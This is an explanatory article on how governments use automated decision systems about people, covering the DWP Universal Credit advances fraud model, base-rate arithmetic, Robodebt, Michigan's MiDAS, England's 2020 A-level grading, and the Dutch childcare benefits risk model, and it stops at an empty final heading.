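# Automated decisions about people in government and business: how they are made, reviewed and held to account

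## How an institution turns data into a decision about a person

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes through a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Legal definitions of the term tend to be narrower. Welfare agencies use software to choose which claims to check. Judges in many American courts see an estimate of a defendant's risk before they decide on bail, and employers, insurers and lenders use similar tools to assess applicants. The institution that uses the software, called the deployer, may write it or buy it from a vendor. Often a person still makes the final decision, at least formally, and much of the argument over these systems is about how much that person's role matters in practice.

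### One request, from the form to the appeal

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment may ask for an advance, which they later repay. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. It once required every applicant to attend an interview first. Within eighteen months of the move to online applications, auditors suspected about 100,000 fraudulent claims, and in 2021 the department introduced a machine learning model as one of several new controls (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP's public record of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes how a request is processed.

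The process starts when the claimant fills in a form and the Universal Credit system passes the details to the model in real time. The system also passes on any mistakes, which are not always the claimant's. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, has complained for years that DWP blames some claimants for failing to declare income from other benefits when the department's own files already show it. Its *Report on Accounts* (2026) put overpayments from overlooking such income at £62 million in 2025–26.

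The model turns the details into a score, here the probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP fitted it to past requests and their recorded outcomes, so it can be no better than those records. DWP's fairness assessment of the system, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct when an employee refuses to pay, so a claimant whom staff wrongly refuse counts as a detected fraud. Leaving a sensitive fact out of the inputs also doesn't guarantee similar treatment. In *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA, a watchdog for EU citizens' rights, accepts that nationality is not a risk factor in the model but reports that foreign nationals were 2.27 times as likely as UK nationals to have a request referred.

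The department has to set a threshold before it can act on a probability. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, explains that requests scoring above the threshold go to staff. The rest are approved automatically unless another check catches them, and the money usually goes out the same day. If the threshold is too low, honest people wait while staff look into them, and if it is too high, the department pays fraudsters.

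The reviewer, an employee, then looks at the available information and approves or declines the request. DWP does not show the reviewer the risk rating or reveal that the model made the referral, and it mixes in some requests that the model rated low risk. This should make automation bias less likely, which means accepting a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. For honest claimants whom the model flags and staff approve, the median extra wait is one day. In many other systems the reviewer sees the score itself, and may not have the time or nerve for an override (a decision that departs from the software's recommendation).

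The same precaution has a drawback when the claimant hears the result, because an employee who does not know that the model picked out a request cannot tell the claimant so. DWP's general privacy policy does mention artificial intelligence. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that to exercise their rights, people need to know when such a tool has played a part in their own case.

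A refused claimant can apply again or appeal in the ordinary way, but has no separate procedure for contesting the model. Someone who waited the extra day and got the money has no refusal to appeal against, so most of the model's false alarms will never reach a tribunal. DWP says the system involves no automated decision-making, because an employee makes every decision on a flagged request. This is true of the refusals that follow a flag, but not of the approvals that go through automatically.

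### Rules, scores and language models

The simplest software applies a fixed rule, a condition written in advance. Much of a benefit system works this way, since legislation sets both who qualifies and how to calculate the amount. Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after a disabled person, stops when the carer's earnings pass a limit. If a carer's pay varies from week to week, whether it passes the limit depends on how the department averages it, and the department's guidance on averaging was faulty. In *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2026), Timms, the minister responsible, set out plans to reassess the affected cases. The faulty guidance was written for staff, but a program following it would have applied it faster and with fewer exceptions.

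A statistical score comes from data on past cases and can be simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant until trial, adds up points for nine factors. Its designers appear to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, and then rounded them to whole numbers so they are easy to add. Machine learning, which the advances model uses, instead tries many versions of a formula on the data and keeps the one with the smallest error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk assessment in criminal courts and could identify only one advanced machine learning tool in real use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most of the tools in this field that are called AI in public debate use older statistical methods. One reason may be that more elaborate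 methods can learn little more from a handful of inputs such as age, charges and criminal history.

Language models process and produce text, and their documented uses in government often don't include making decisions about people. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft's Copilot for drafting documents and for sorting and prioritising incoming email. Sorting can still affect people if it determines whose email staff read first. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that language models could in theory also predict behaviour from material that older tools cannot use, such as clinical reports, and that this would raise new doubts about what the resulting numbers measure.

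Official registers give a rough idea of how common these systems are. American federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half, 1,818, had reached at least the pilot stage, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally of the same list, counts 445 uses that agencies designated as high-impact, a label that requires agencies to test the system and offer a way to appeal. The doubling overstates the growth in use. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that the increase probably reflected new uses, better reporting and NASA, whose list grew more than twentyfold to 425.

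Britain's register is smaller, with 125 published records according to *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* on the OECD's AI website. The number of systems is a poor guide to the number of people affected. The advances model, for example, has a single record, from which DWP withheld the scale of its use. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* puts the figure at around one million people in a year. Neither register covers private employers, insurers or lenders.

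### Ten thousand claimants

Suppose 10,000 people claim a benefit and 200 of them are overpaid because of fraud. The base rate, the share of a group in which the predicted outcome occurs, is 2%. A model flags 60% of the fraudulent claimants and 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid through fraud | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
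| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

The 490 are false positives, people flagged for something they did not do, and they make up about four in five of the 610 people flagged. The 80 are false negatives, fraudulent claimants whom the model missed. Most flags are wrong even though the model is working as it should, because innocent claimants outnumber fraudulent ones forty-nine to one, and 5% of the larger group is more people than 60% of the smaller. If the base rate were 20%, the same model would flag 1,200 guilty people and 400 innocent ones, and three in four flags would be correct.

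Headline measures can hide the fact that a tool is wrong about most of the people it flags. The model classifies 94.3% of the claimants correctly, but flagging nobody would be correct for 98%. It also does about ten times better than picking claimants at random, since nearly 20% of the people it flags have committed fraud, compared with 2% of all claimants.

DWP's main published claim for the advances model is a comparison of this kind. It says the model is around three times as effective at finding fraud as a control sample. The fairness assessment does not give the share of flagged requests that were honest. DWP describes the control sample as high-risk and low-risk requests combined "in equal proportions", which presumably means that it drew the same fraction of each group. If it had drawn equal numbers, half the control sample would have the same fraud rate as the flagged requests, and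 the ratio could not exceed two.

The real base rate is also hard to determine. The National Audit Office reports that 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26 went on overpayments due to fraud. That share of money could come from many people taking a little or a few taking a lot, so it cannot go into the table above.

The table also doesn't show what the agency should do about the 610 people flagged. A prediction is an estimate, such as a 30% chance that a request is fraudulent, while a recommendation is a proposal to pay, check or refuse the request. To turn a prediction into a recommendation, an institution needs a threshold and a policy. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that choosing the threshold is a question of values that the data cannot settle. Suppose the agency lowers the threshold, so that the model flags 80% of the fraudulent claimants and 15% of the others. It now catches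 160 fraudulent claimants instead of 120, but flags 1,470 innocent people instead of 490. Whether catching 40 more fraudulent claimants justifies putting 980 more innocent people under suspicion depends a good deal on what a flag leads to, which could be a day's delay or months without income.

Official statements can depend on the same distinction. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) gives the answer that DWP does not use them "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This answer is consistent with the advances model only if a check before payment does not count as an investigation. The following month the department was testing another model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again stressed that staff would make all the decisions, as IBTimes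 UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A real agency could not fill in that table, because it would check only the 610 flagged claimants and pay the other 9,390. In its files, the 80 missed frauds would look just like honest claims. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which earlier decisions determine whose outcomes can be observed. In a criminal court, the missing outcomes are those of the people judged to be risks. A judge who releases a defendant finds out whether that person comes back for trial, but nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

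The gap makes false negatives hard to count, and it can also affect the next version of the model. If the agency treats every unflagged claim as honest and retrains on those records, a type of fraud that the first model never caught will enter the data as good behaviour. It is also risky to fill the gap by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same age and record, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that isn't in the file. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of what a judge can see and an algorithm cannot.

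DWP partly remedies this by also sending staff a random sample of low-risk requests. Some people are then checked for no reason specific to them, and the resulting label is still an employee's opinion, but the department learns something about what the model misses. Courts can hardly release defendants at random. A 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss, instead relied on the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. The defendants whom lenient judges released show how some of those whom strict judges jailed would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges would jail, the researchers had to test a range of assumptions.

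### Three separate questions

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort the research on court risk tools by three questions: how well the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than people do unaided, and what happens to decisions when people use it. The same questions apply to tools used in a benefit office or a bank.

People and software can reach different answers because different things affect their decisions. The software uses only the recorded facts and treats them consistently. A person has those facts and others, some of them informative, but can also be swayed by fatigue, a defendant's manner and other things that predict little or nothing.

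In the example of the 10,000 claimants, the model detects fraud far better than chance, so it does reasonably well on the first question. Of the 610 claims it flags, 120 are fraudulent. If experienced caseworkers choosing 610 claims on their own judgment would have found 150 frauds, the model is worse than the staff. If they would have found 60, the model is better, but its effect still depends on how caseworkers use it. Caseworkers who distrust it may approve every claim it flags, in which case it makes no difference. Caseworkers who trust it completely will refuse all 610 and turn away 490 honest people. A model that finds fewer frauds than the staff can even improve their decisions, if it catches frauds they tend to miss.

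Following Kleinberg and colleagues, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compare the three questions to the phases of a drug trial, in which a treatment that does well early must still pass the later tests. They read the evidence from the courts as showing that the tools have real predictive power, that comparisons with human judgment give mixed results, and that the tools have had at most a modest effect on actual pretrial and sentencing decisions.

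The public evidence on the advances model is thinner. The threefold improvement bears on the first question, but it was measured against a random sample, so it cannot show whether experienced staff would have chosen better. On the third question, according to Trendall, the department told MPs that over three years employees had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model rated high-risk, and that this had directly saved less than £5 million. Those figures describe the combined results of the model and the staff. They don't show how many of the 7,000 requests the other controls would have stopped anyway, or how many came from people who had told the truth.

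## Debts, fraud findings and grades issued by rule

Software can harm many people without predicting anything about them. Between 2013 and 2020, governments in Michigan, Australia and England used programs to issue fraud findings, debts and exam grades. The programs applied conditions and arithmetic that officials had approved beforehand. None used machine learning, and none scored people for risk the way the Dutch tax authority's software did to choose childcare benefit claims for checking. Most of the harm came from the programs doing what officials had asked for, so testing whether they followed their rules would not have prevented it.

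### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Australia's unemployment and student benefits depend on what the claimant earns each fortnight, and claimants report those earnings themselves. The tax office has records of what employers paid them, but usually as a total for a longer period. Officials had long compared the two sets of records, a procedure called data matching, and treated a difference as a reason to look further. Staff reviewed the files with the largest differences and often asked the claimant and the employer for details, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. Only 7% of the differences led to a debt, the legal scholar Terry Carney noted in AUSPUBLAW's *Robo-Debt Illegality* (2018).

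Under the scheme that became known as Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services stopped making those enquiries. According to the judgment approving the latest compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the software took a person's income from the tax records and spread it evenly over a period, a method called income averaging. It then compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the figures suggested an overpayment, the person had to explain the difference or end up with a debt.

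An example with invented figures shows how averaging income could produce a debt that a person doesn't owe. Someone earns $2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, loses the job, and spends the other 16 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings. The tax office correctly records $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly earnings above $150, an income of $1,000 reduces the payment by half of $850, or $425.

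| Illustrative case | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each of the 10 working fortnights | $2,600 | $1,000 |
| Earnings in each of the 16 fortnights on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit reduction in each of those 16 fortnights | $0 | $425 |
| Debt for the year | $0 | $6,800 |

The person reported everything truthfully and owes nothing. The tax figure and the division are both correct, but averaging assigned $16,000 of wages to fortnights when the person had no work.

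Averaging can also understate a debt, so it was a poor way of catching people who really had been overpaid. Someone who stays on benefits all year and earns $600 every second fortnight should have their benefits reduced by $225 in each of 13 fortnights, or $2,925 in total. Averaging treats the income as $300 every fortnight and gives a reduction of $75 in each of 26 fortnights, or $1,950. If this person had hidden the earnings, averaging would have recovered only two-thirds of the real debt.

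The method works only for people with steady pay, which people who need benefits for part of a year tend not to have. In The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the later public inquiry, singled out students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* reports that Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017 and recalled thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

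### Disproving a debt

An agency that says someone owes it money must normally show that the debt exists. Robodebt reversed this burden of proof in practice, although no legislation had done so. The department had the power to obtain wage records from employers and banks, but it left former claimants to find the evidence. Some alleged overpayments dated back to the 2010–11 financial year, according to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. A person might therefore need pay slips from a casual job held five years earlier, with an employer that had since closed.

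Failing to reply was enough to create a debt, which the department then collected from later benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts. Beach put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each. The government recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. A proper calculation later showed that some of these people did owe at least as much as the government had taken, but nobody could tell who they were from their average income.

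### Warnings inside the government

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings and that averaging might be inconsistent with it. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, received a briefing that said the department had advised that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March the proposal intended for Cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. Its drafters did not mention averaging and wrote, falsely, that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission, in passages that Beach quoted, concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had been reversed. Morrison rejected the finding.

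The Royal Commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission. The agency's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that investigators found one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled the social services department in 2015 during work on the Cabinet submission. They found that a second, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The agency cleared the other four. It sent neither case to prosecutors, because key admissions would have been inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

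Some claimants appealed and won. In March 2017 Carney, then a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that raising debts by averaging was unlawful. Carney made four more such rulings that year, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. But the tribunal's first tier sits in private and does not publish its decisions, and the government appealed none of its 220 rulings against Robodebt. Carney says in the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023) that the government did not appeal because doing so would have made the rulings public and put the scheme at risk. Each successful claimant got rid of one debt, but the department kept using the same rule for everyone else.

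By the start of 2017, almost three years before Robodebt ended, public criticism of it was loud. The Royal Commission thought that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. It found that Alan Tudge, the human services minister, had instead used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, and it called this an abuse of power.

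### Defeat in court, and compensation

A test case brought by Deanna Amato ended the scheme. According to Carney (2020), the government conceded that it could not defend the case and abandoned Robodebt the next morning, 19 November 2019. After the court ruled later that month, the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, was still describing the change as a refinement that affected a "small cohort", according to InDaily's *Robo-debt should be legally dead* (2019). Six months later the government announced it would repay an estimated $721 million to around 373,000 people.

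Those repayments returned money that the government should never have taken. Compensation for the harm came separately, through a class action that began on the day the scheme ended and that the government first settled in 2021 for about $112 million. The Royal Commission sat from August 2022 to July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Prime Minister Albanese repeated those words in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day the commission reported. The commission also brought to light thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. These supported a more serious claim, misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or did not care whether they were.

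The claimants reopened the case, and on 23 June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million on top of the first. Of this, $475 million is for compensation, up to $60 million for administering the payments and up to $13.5 million for legal costs. People can take a fixed $1,750 if the government collected more from them than they owed. Those who paid nothing back, or who owed at least what the government collected, can take $1,000 if they show some loss. Claimants who think they suffered more can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of $50,000 for psychiatric injury. If a Robodebt contributed to someone's death, close relatives who became mentally ill as a result can claim.

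As of October 2026, fixed payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments were due to start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The company that funded the litigation is appealing because Beach allowed it $35 million out of the compensation money and it had sought $71 million, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

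The settlement has put part of the burden of proof back on the people who were harmed. One objector told the court that many victims had been too poor to see a doctor at the time, and so had no records of the harm they now had to prove. Claimants also had to register, which the first settlement had not required. About 125,000 did, according to SBS. Even if all of them had unlawful debts, they would make up fewer than three in ten of the people with such debts.

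### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency used the same kind of average and drew a harsher conclusion from it. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it worked in its *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and if they did not break them down by week, the program divided them equally among the 13 weeks. A worker who lost a job halfway through a quarter and then claimed benefits would therefore appear to have been working while claiming them.

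Robodebt alleged overpayments, but MiDAS also made findings of fraud. Fraud in Michigan requires an intentional and material misstatement or omission, and MiDAS had no way to establish what anyone intended. Instead, it sent claimants a questionnaire, which they had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post, and it treated a missing answer as proof of intentional fraud. Some answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant denied any intention to deceive. These included ticking "I needed the money" when asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits, or ticking an option that said someone else had filed or certified the claim.

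Many people never saw the questionnaire because the agency was reviewing six years of claims and wrote to old addresses without checking them. Its emails asked people to look at their online accounts but did not mention fraud. After a finding, claimants had 30 days to appeal. The penalty was twice the overpayment if that was under $500 and four times otherwise, with interest of 1% a month. The agency billed one claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. To collect, it could take tax refunds and part of a person's wages.

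This severity was partly deliberate. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had recommended automation to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive, though that reluctance might have served as a safeguard in another system.

News reports often give MiDAS an error rate of 93%. This figure comes from a partial review in which the agency re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a review of all the cases (Michigan Public, 2016). The next year, the agency finished reviewing 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator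 (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017). In total, it reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%.

In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received too much but had not meant to cheat. The most common error was therefore about intent, which was the basis for the penalty. Other errors were about money, including cases in which the wages were from weeks when the person was not claiming. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, records obtained by the Detroit Free Press also indicated that a fault in importing data often led the agency to accuse people without all the information it needed.

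Human involvement may explain some of the gap between 85% and 44%, but the cases that reached an investigator may have been stronger to begin with. It is also unclear how much independent judgment staff exercised. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions. The federal court found that people did carry out some stages, but that staff who made fraud findings could use the same decision trees as the program. The agency estimated that only about 14.8% of findings might count as "auto-adjudication" as the original plaintiffs defined it, but its own review attributed 64% of cases to the computer program. Whether the system was mostly automated therefore depends on the definition.

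Claimants sued in April 2015, and in August the agency switched off automatic fraud findings. In November, the US Department of Labor concluded that the practice had broken federal law, partly because the agency inferred claimants' intent without having staff assess it. Refunds after the full review came to more than $20.8 million.

Compensation took longer and reached few people. In another case, *Bauserman*, the state supreme court ruled in 2019 that only people who first had money taken on or after 9 March 2015 could join, and in 2022 that they could seek damages. The parties then settled for $20 million (Michigan Department of Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022), and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. The claimants' lawyers say just over 3,000 people can share the money (Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, *Bauserman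 Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*), while the agency's review had covered the cases of 49,910 people. In Cahoo's federal suit, the trial judge refused to allow a class action, and an appeals court held two agency supervisors immune from the remaining claims because existing law had not clearly forbidden what they did (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

### England's grades, reversed in four days

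In 2020 England cancelled its A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic. The regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Teachers tend to estimate generously, and Ofqual wanted results in line with earlier years, so for larger classes it used only the ranking. Its model took the grades the school had achieved in that subject over the previous three years, adjusted them for how the new students' earlier exam results compared with those of past students, and assigned the resulting grades in rank order.

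Suppose this gives a class of 20 a distribution of 10% A, 30% B, 40% C, 15% D and 5% fail. The top two students get an A, the next six get a B, and so on down to the lowest-ranked student, who fails however good their work was. If the distribution contains no A*, the best student cannot get one. For very small classes, Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates, because a few past results are a poor guide to a school's performance. Private schools have more such classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

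Students received their results on Thursday 13 August. About 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. The following Monday, after protests and threats of legal action, the government and Ofqual gave every student the teacher's grade, or the model's if that was higher.

A student had even less chance of disproving a result than an Australian had of disproving a Robodebt. Old pay slips could show that a debt was wrong, but there was no script to check for an exam that had never taken place. Appeals had to go through the school and could not challenge the teachers' ranking. But students could easily compare their result with the grade their teacher had put forward. They also all received their results on the same morning, and Ofqual published the national downgrade rate that day. Robodebt letters went out over four years to people who did not know one another, and many recipients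 could not tell a false debt from an honest mistake of their own. In Michigan, some people learned they had been accused of fraud only after the appeal deadline had passed.

The governments also had different reasons to keep their systems. Australia's Cabinet had approved Robodebt as the main part of a package expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, so admitting the error meant giving up the savings and repaying the money it had collected. England's ministers had no savings to lose by reversing the downgrades, and they could use the teachers' estimates instead. They also had less time, because universities were filling places that week, and Scotland had reversed its own downgrades two days before England's results came out. Three cases are too few to show which of these factors mattered most. Under the teachers' estimates, more than a third of A-level entries received an A or A*, compared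 with about a quarter the year before, and some universities had more students holding valid offers than they had places.

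## Risk scores that choose whom to investigate for benefit fraud

A fraud risk score only determines whose file an investigator opens, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS issued debts and fraud findings themselves. Agencies that use risk scores usually stress that an employee still decides what happens to the benefit. But an investigation is a burden even on people who have done nothing wrong. In Amsterdam, officials can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and applicants may have to wait longer for money they need. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser for the city, said more than half of its investigations of new applications find no wrongdoing, and that in such cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

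### How old investigations shape new ones

To build a risk score, an agency starts with the files of people it has already investigated and marks each file according to whether staff found something wrong. It fits a model to those files, scores everyone who is now claiming, and refers the claimants with the highest scores to investigators. It then adds the investigators' findings to the data for the next version of the model.

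The people in the old files are seldom a fair sample of claimants. Rotterdam's investigators had selected people through anonymous tips, random draws and campaigns aimed at particular groups, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, analysed the city's model and explains in *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* how such a mixture can skew a model even if nobody meant to discriminate. To illustrate its example with invented numbers, suppose that one in five men and one in five women have an error in their claim. The agency checks 100 men at random and finds 20 errors. It also checks 100 women about whom it has received tips and, because the tips are often right, finds 40. A model fitted to these 200 files will rate women as twice as risky as men, although errors are equally common in both groups.

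Lighthouse, like many critics, expects a feedback loop in which the agency checks more women, finds more errors among them and becomes surer that women are the problem. This can happen, particularly if the agency counts the errors but ignores how many checks it made, or if investigators search harder through the files of people they already suspect. But retraining can also reduce an overestimate of women's risk. If the agency now checks large numbers of ordinary women, it will find errors in about one in five, and the next version's estimate will fall. An underestimate is harder to correct because the agency hardly checks the people its model rates as safe, a problem known as selective labels. Both Rotterdam and the Dutch tax authority checked some people at random, as DWP does, which makes an underestimate easier to find.

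### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state covers much of working parents' childcare costs. The tax authority's benefits arm pays the money in advance and settles the account later. During the 2010s it accused thousands of parents of fraud, often wrongly, and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

The authority's risk model did discriminate, but the official evidence suggests that it selected only a minority of the scandal's victims. Even so, people often blame the scandal on an algorithm. The Pulitzer Center article, for example, goes straight from the risk model to the nearly 35,000 parents whom the authority wrongly accused.

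The authority used the model from April 2013 to November 2019, for rent benefit as well as childcare benefit. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the state secretary for finance to the lower house of parliament, explains how it worked. Each month, before payments went out, the software gave every pending award a score from 0 to 1 for the risk that it contained a mistake. The average score was 0.05, and more than nine in ten were below 0.2. Staff had no fixed threshold and took as many of the highest-scoring awards as they had time to check. They originally built the model from applications they had judged correct or incorrect by hand, and later retrained it partly on applications it had selected.

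The employees who did the checks knew neither the score nor the reason for the check. DWP now takes the same precaution in Britain. The precaution did little for Dutch parents, because the problem was what a check could lead to. New applicants sometimes waited months for a first payment. Existing claimants kept getting their old amount during a check, but not any increase they had asked for.

One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Having only foreign nationalities raised the score, while people with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Officials included this input partly because of a recent fraud involving Bulgarians and partly because staff said non-Dutch applicants made more mistakes. Nationality alone could not trigger a check. According to the state secretary, its influence fell over time as retraining added more correct applications from non-Dutch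 people, and the authority removed it from the childcare model in October 2018. If that account is right, retraining did correct the feedback loop, but it took more than five years.

In a second letter, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022), the state secretary said that the model had also used a partly similar input, the age of a person's citizen service number. The documentation described this as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. Staff had checked about 79,000 people between 2014 and 2019 because of the model. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. Any method that looked for large overpayments would have produced some of this over-representation, since people on low incomes receive the largest benefits.

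The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three unlawful uses of nationality (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021). The tax authority had kept records of Dutch people's second nationalities without needing them, had used nationality in the risk model, and, separately from the model, had used it to look for organised fraud. The regulator found the last two uses discriminatory.

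The Dutch tax office received a larger fine, €3.7 million, for a blacklist of about 270,000 suspected fraudsters that covered taxes as well as benefits, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). An internal investigation found that managers had told staff to treat nationality and appearance as signs of possible fraud, according to WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Some people on the list later received between €375 and just over €1,000. Most were to get only an apology, because the ministry said that being listed had not harmed them (DutchNews.nl, 2025).

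### Small mistakes and full repayment

How much a parent could lose after a check depended on the law and on how officials read it. Until the end of 2019, the authority could stop the benefit and reclaim it if a document was missing or if the parent had not paid a small part of their own share of the childcare costs. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the benefit covers €10,800, and the parent must pay the remaining €1,200 but can prove only €1,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the benefit by about €200. Under the strict reading, the parent had no right to any benefit for the year and owed the full €10,800. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading for years and abandoned it in October 2019.

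Officials could also label a parent's debt as the result of intent or gross negligence and then refuse a payment plan. For some periods, any debt above a set amount was given this label. This was a fixed rule of the kind Michigan used, and it treated the size of a debt as evidence of the parent's state of mind.

Many parents came under suspicion without any score. According to Nextens, a tax publisher, the authority abruptly stopped childcare benefit for hundreds of families in 2014 because of what it called signs of fraud, and asked for evidence only afterwards. The decision was justified in 27 cases.

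### How much the model caused

In Eerste Kamer's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), the government tried to isolate the model's effect. The model had selected almost 93,000 applications from more than 80,000 people, and about 26,000 of the applications were for childcare benefit. About 5,500 of those people were officially recognised victims of the affair. That is about 16% of the 35,000 victims usually cited, though some of the 5,500 may have got into trouble through a different check.

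The researchers then compared 600 childcare files that the model had selected with 600 that staff had checked because the parent received a large benefit.

| Childcare benefit files | Selected by the model | Selected for a large benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff marked the person for manual checks in future | 233 of 600 | 186 of 600 |
| The person went on the blacklist within a year | 17 of 600 | 24 of 600 |
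| The person was later recognised as a victim | 146 of 500 | 145 of 500 |

The last row leaves out 100 files in each group that the researchers picked because the parent was a recognised victim. They also picked the other files by outcome, so the percentages don't describe everyone the authority checked, but the two columns are still roughly comparable. The study found no sign that staff treated the model's selections more harshly. Those selections carried the future-check mark more often, but the mark seldom led to new demands for evidence.

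The study has limits. Employees of the benefits service read the files, although two outside professors reviewed the method and results. The employees recorded what staff had done without asking whether it was right. The service had also used data prepared for the model to find parents with large benefits, so the comparison group was not fully independent. Fraud teams also sometimes saw the risk scores, although the government had at first denied this.

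Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't show that the model was harmless. The law and the officials who applied it made a check dangerous, but if every check carried the same risk of ruin, selecting people for checks also determined who faced that risk. The model selected a disproportionate number of single, poor and foreign people.

Missing or incomplete replies to letters may have made the model look more accurate than it was. Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of the applications it selected. But in the childcare sample, staff had written to 448 people for information, received no full answer from 221, and sent a reminder to only 71 of those. In some cases they stopped the benefit when they sent the reminder, although the law required them to wait until its deadline had passed. Some of the applications fed back into the model as "incorrect" may only have lacked a full reply.

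### Compensation in 2026

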